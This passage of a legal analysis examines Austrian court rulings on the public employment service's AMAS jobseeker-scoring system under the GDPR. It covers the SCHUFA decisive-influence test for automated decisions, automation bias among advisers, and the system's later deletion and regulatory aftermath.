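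Section 25(11), which the court quoted without examining, deserved more attention. It exempts the AMS from the data protection impact assessment, the analysis of risks that the GDPR normally requires before high-risk processing. The GDPR allows such an exemption only if the law regulates the specific processing operation, or set of operations, and the legislator has already assessed the impact. Section 25 does not mention AMAS, so it is difficult to see how it could have met this condition for that system.

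Finally, the court rejected the argument that profiling needs a stricter legal basis than other processing. It observed that Articles 6 and 9 do not refer to the definition of profiling, and that the GDPR deals with the special dangers of profiling in Article 22. The DSB therefore lost completely on its first ground, but won the appeal on its second.

### What this means for other agencies

An Austrian agency that advises people or hands out discretionary support can now add profiling to its existing powers fairly easily, because it does not need a law that mentions profiling. It needs a clearly described public task and a provision that lets it use the relevant data for that task. If the data are sensitive, the task must also serve a substantial public interest and the law must contain safeguards.

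Section 1(2) still applies, however, to agencies that issue formal decisions. In *Austria*, a survey of automated administrative decisions, Zußner (2026) finds no general legal basis for automation by Austrian authorities, but lists specific statutes for matters such as student grants and exemptions from traffic bans. The tax authorities' automated risk assessment of returns, another of Zußner's examples, would probably also count as official authority, since it helps to prepare a formal decision. How specifically the law must regulate a score may therefore depend on whether the score leads to a tax bill or to a place on a course, even if the course matters more to the person concerned.

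The ruling is also narrower than it can appear. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco correctly write that the court confirmed the lawfulness of the AMS's data processing under Articles 6 and 9, but the GDPR also requires data to be accurate and limited to what is necessary. When the DSB cited a European judgment on mass data retention, the Supreme Administrative Court replied that the judgment concerned the second of these requirements, data minimisation, on which the DSB had not based its order. Another agency could still lose a case on either requirement.

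The court supported its view of Article 6 by citing two commentaries, one by Kastelitz, Hötzendorfer and Tschohl and the other by Buchner and Petri. On Article 9, it cited an essay by Schörghofer and Warter. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco report this part of the ruling without objecting to it.

The best scholarly support for the DSB is indirect. Fröhlich and Spiecker genannt Döhmann argue that attributing a group's traits to an individual is already an interference. If they are right, the score affects a person separately from the collection of the data behind it, much as the DSB claimed, and it is reasonable to ask for a law that addresses the score. But they were not writing about how specific such a law must be, and their argument does not resolve the problem that Article 6(3) leaves more specific rules optional.

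The same disagreement about parliament's role has since returned on a larger scale. In *No human required* (September 2026), epicenter.works criticizes a government bill that would let authorities issue fully automated formal decisions, with the qualifying proceedings determined largely by regulation. The group argues that the Austrian constitution requires parliament to make such choices itself. Its argument is stronger than the DSB's was, because authorities exercise official authority when they issue formal decisions, while the court held that the AMS did not do so when it gave advice.

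Article 22 is the main remaining obstacle for agencies on the AMS's side of that line. The court found that nothing in the Public Employment Service Act permitted the kind of automated decision the DSB had alleged. The AMS could therefore calculate its scores under the existing law as long as they did not, in effect, decide which group a jobseeker belonged to.

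## The 2023 and 2025 rulings on human advisers and automated decisions

The Supreme Administrative Court waited to rule on Article 22 until the EU's Court of Justice had decided a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay a loan and passes the scores to banks. In October 2021 an administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, even though the bank decides whether to grant the loan.

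The Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the score has a decisive ("maßgeblich" in German) influence on the bank's choice, meaning that the bank essentially follows it.

The Austrian Verwaltungsgerichtshof quotes the Court of Justice's reasoning at length in its ruling. The Court of Justice examined the three conditions of Article 22 in turn. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. It held that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling and so met the requirement of automated processing. It found a significant effect on the person because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

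Which step counts as the decision matters a great deal. If it is the bank's refusal, the question is whether a human took part, and an employee's glance at the file might be enough to count as taking part. If it is the score, no human took part, and the bank's behaviour matters only because it determines how strongly the score affects the customer.

The Court of Justice chose the second reading to close a gap in legal protection. If the score only prepared the bank's decision, Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA, and customers could not use the GDPR's rules on automated decisions to make SCHUFA explain the logic of their scores. The bank might owe them an explanation, but it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the scores.

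The judgment sets no threshold for how often a score must determine the outcome to count as decisive. A score that does so in almost every case qualifies, but the court did not need to rule on whether two thirds of cases would be enough.

### How the test applied to AMAS

Two weeks later, the Supreme Administrative Court applied the test to the AMS. It held that the integration score was an automated decision if it decisively influenced a jobseeker's customer group and so had legal or similarly significant effects. This could be true even though the adviser made the final decision, because the bank also makes the final decision on a loan. The court noted that the distinction between the score and the final decision might be purely formal.

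The Federal Administrative Court had found in 2020 that instructions and training would keep advisers from adopting the computer's result without question. The Supreme Administrative Court said this might show that the grouping did not rest exclusively on AMAS, but that the score could still be decisive. Both would be true if an adviser thought about every score but nearly always confirmed it.

The comparison with SCHUFA is imperfect. The Court of Justice was concerned about an arrangement in which one company calculates the score and another acts on it. The AMS did both, so a jobseeker could have asked it about either step. The Supreme Administrative Court did not discuss this difference. Its conclusion is still reasonable, because otherwise any organisation could avoid Article 22 by having an employee confirm each result.

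If Article 22 applied, the AMS needed a law that authorised the automated decision, because nobody had relied on a contract or on consent. The Public Employment Service Act evidently contained no suitable provision. The court left open whether one existed elsewhere, because under recital 41 of the GDPR a legal basis need not be an act of parliament, and the lower court had not checked for another clear and foreseeable provision.

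Such a provision would have been hard to find, since it also had to contain safeguards. The Court of Justice lists sound statistical methods, measures to correct errors and prevent discrimination, and the person's right to have a human intervene, to state their view and to contest the decision. The AMS's best chance was therefore to show that the score was not decisive.

The Supreme Administrative Court could not settle this itself because the lower court had not established which other factors would count, how much weight they would have, or what procedure the AMS intended for using the score. It sent the case back for an oral hearing. It also left open whether placement in a group affected jobseekers significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, a question the DSB had raised in its appeal.

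### The judgment of 1 September 2025

The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban for the second time in judgment W256 2235360-1/36E. *Privacy in Bavaria* (2025), a newsletter from Bavaria's data protection commissioner (BayLfD), lists the judgment as a ruling on how Article 22 relates to Article 6 and applies to a model of job chances.

According to PPC Land, a digital marketing trade publication, the court applied the SCHUFA test but distinguished the case on its facts, finding that the advisers' involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature".

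The court relied first on how advisers chose a jobseeker's group. They always held a personal interview before deciding, and they had been trained to assess job prospects independently and to look for things the system did not record, such as motivation and the details of a person's qualifications. Where their view differed from the score, they were "authorized or even obliged" to depart from it.

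A second set of safeguards prevented the system from overwriting an adviser's change to a jobseeker's group. Without them, a correction might have lasted only a few weeks, because AMAS recalculated the score every month. The adviser's change did not alter the calculation itself. In a script for conversations with jobseekers, the AMS told advisers to explain that nobody could intervene in the calculation, but that advisers could add their own classification and their view always counted for more than the computer's result.

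Advisers could also read an explanation of the classification, and each regional office had an AMAS representative who checked whether a doubtful result was plausible. The offices monitored how often advisers made changes, so managers could step in if someone routinely accepted the computer's proposal. Jobseekers could complain to an ombudsperson at each office, and advisers had to record any disagreement and explain their reasoning.

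The interview and the duty to depart from the score are much better evidence against decisive influence than the ombudsperson is, because they concern how the adviser reaches a view. An ombudsperson helps a jobseeker who objects, but most people who receive a plausible-looking percentage from a public office probably won't object, and in those cases the complaints channel does not make the adviser less dependent on the score.

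The court described the duty to depart from the algorithm's classification as applying in each individual case, but advisers were still bound by the AMS's fixed rules and by the perspective check required before moving a jobseeker down into the low group. Although these restrictions mostly protected jobseekers from a worse classification, they left advisers with less freedom than the judgment suggests.

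PPC Land also reports that people in the low group could use 90–95% of the support measures and were excluded only from expensive specialised training. This is relevant to whether the grouping affected people significantly, but the percentage is a poor measure of what they lost, because one skilled-worker course may be worth more to a jobseeker than a dozen application workshops. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the 2022 study by Eppel and colleagues, which lists four kinds of support that the AMS no longer planned to offer generally to the low group.

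### Automation bias and the missing figures

The DSB argued that rules of this kind do not reliably change behaviour. It cited expert reports that people tend to accept a computer's recommendation without using their own judgement (automation bias), and said the score might influence advisers without their noticing.

The court replied that the AMS had taken enough measures to prevent this and to correct it where it occurred. It saw "no indications that the consultants would nevertheless use AMAS as a decisive factor".

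This reasoning relies mainly on the AMS's instructions to advisers, although the claim it answers was about how people behave in practice. PPC Land quotes findings on duties, training and controls, but gives no figures on how often advisers changed the group the computer had assigned during the trial that began in November 2018. The court may have had such figures.

The court's approach has some merit. The AMS had never used the system nationwide, so the court had to judge a plan. The Supreme Administrative Court had also asked what procedure the AMS intended. By the time it asked, the AMS had deleted everything connected with AMAS, possibly including the records that would have shown what advisers did.

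But the absence of indications is weak support for finding that the score was not decisive. In the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice pointed out that whoever processes personal data must be able to show that the processing is lawful. On that principle, the AMS had the primary responsibility to show that its advisers judged independently, and the DSB did not have to prove that they didn't.

The most useful figure available comes from the AMS's pilot, in which advisers agreed with the computer in three out of four cases. If they had disagreed as often in regular use, AMAS would have looked quite different from SCHUFA, where a bad score almost always led to a refusal.

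However, the rate at which advisers agree with the computer can't alone show how much its score influences them. Suppose advisers would choose the computer's group for 75 of 100 jobseekers without seeing the score, and for 95 after seeing it. The score has then changed the outcome for about 20 people. A manager who checks the records sees only five corrections, and can't tell whether the computer was usually right or the advisers had stopped thinking. This also limits the monitoring the court relied on, because an office would need to know how often its advisers ought to disagree.

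The AMS could have tested this during the trial by having some advisers classify jobseekers before seeing the score and comparing their choices with those of colleagues who saw it first. The outside research that the labour ministry, BMASGK, had promised in its leaflet might have produced such data, but the ban came before it could.

Another reason to expect that advisers would often have accepted the computer's choice of group is that they had to give reasons for changing it but not for confirming it. The DSB had also argued that advisers would have less time for each interview. Most people in that position would object only when the computer was obviously wrong. Whether the score would then have had a decisive influence depends on how many cases were close, and nobody has published that figure for AMAS.

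The 2025 judgment is easier to defend as a ruling on the system's design than as a finding about how advisers would have used it.

### The end of AMAS

The victory had little practical value for the AMS. In VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, a report based on the Austrian news agency APA, AMS board member Johannes Kopf says that the DSB's decision had prohibited storing and processing the data as well as using the system. So in autumn 2020 the AMS deleted everything it had developed for AMAS.

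The timing is puzzling, because the ban was not due to take effect until 1 January 2021 and the Federal Administrative Court annulled it two weeks before then. PPC Land writes that the AMS kept the voluntary pilot going while it waited for the courts, which contradicts Kopf's account. Kopf's is more credible because he was speaking about his own organisation.

He valued the lost work at about €2.5 million, more than ten times the €237,000 that the AMS had paid Synthesis Forschung under the development contract. The rest presumably includes the AMS's own staff time, software and training, but VOL.AT gives no breakdown.

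Kopf felt vindicated and complained of public prejudgments, sometimes made "against better knowledge". He also ruled out a revival, saying that too much time had passed and that today one would probably use AI instead of the regression calculations used then. The AMS continued its own research and its exchanges with employment services in other European countries.

The Federal Administrative Court did not allow an ordinary appeal. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), an entry in the EU agency's database on platform work, notes that the DSB could still file an extraordinary appeal. The Supreme Administrative Court itself would then decide whether the legal question is important enough to hear.

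There is no public sign that the DSB did so. The Datenschutzbehörde's activity report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026), does not list the AMS case among the year's important rulings. In its December newsletter, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) reported on an extraordinary appeal in a video surveillance case but did not mention the AMS case. Both publications cover only selected cases, so these omissions are weak evidence. Any appeal would have concerned a system that no longer existed.

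### The test after AMAS

The Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) has since made the decisive-influence test harder to meet for people who want to know how a company scored them. On 11 June 2026 it ruled in the case of a man who had asked a credit agency to explain the logic behind his score, which a mail-order company had looked up in April 2019. Such companies use credit scores to decide whether a customer may pay by invoice or in instalments, and a bad score can lead to an automatic refusal.

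The DSB had ordered the agency to provide the information, and the Federal Administrative Court had upheld the order, reasoning that the score was a decisive factor in how companies dealt with customers. The Supreme Administrative Court set this judgment aside. Citing its AMAS ruling, it held that the score must have decisively influenced a specific decision about the person, and that this decision must have affected the person significantly. The lower court had established none of this, and the mere possibility of such a decision was not enough.

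This leaves people like him in an awkward position, because they may need the explanation to find out whether the score decided anything.

The 2026 ruling was about one person's right to information, so it doesn't necessarily undermine the DSB's original case against AMAS, which rested partly on the possibility that some advisers would rely on the score alone. A regulator that bans a system before its launch can't point to a specific decision, because none has been made. If courts required one, the DSB could act under Article 22 only after people had suffered the effects. That would fit badly with the SCHUFA judgment, under which Article 22 is a general prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

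A new version of AMAS would also have to comply with the EU's AI Act, which applies alongside the GDPR. The act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing eligibility for essential public benefits and services, which might well cover a system that helps to decide who gets a training course. It is less certain that a regression model like the old one would count as AI. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems can remain aware of automation bias. This was the DSB's main worry, and the developer would have to address it when designing the system.

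In a newsletter from spring 2026, the Datenschutzbehörde (2026) reported that Austria had still not named the authorities that would supervise the act. The DSB must become one of them for certain high-risk systems, and its head, Matthias Schmidl, warned that it could not enforce the act without more staff. The EU's legislators were meanwhile negotiating a possible delay to the high-risk duties.

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission also proposed changing Article 22, as part of a package of amendments to the GDPR. The new text would list the cases in which an organisation may make a fully automated decision, and would clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would help lenders more than public employment services, which would still need a law authorising such decisions. The proposal keeps the phrase "based solely on automated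 processing", so the SCHUFA test would presumably still apply. In December 2025 the DSB expected negotiations on the package to take at least two to three years.
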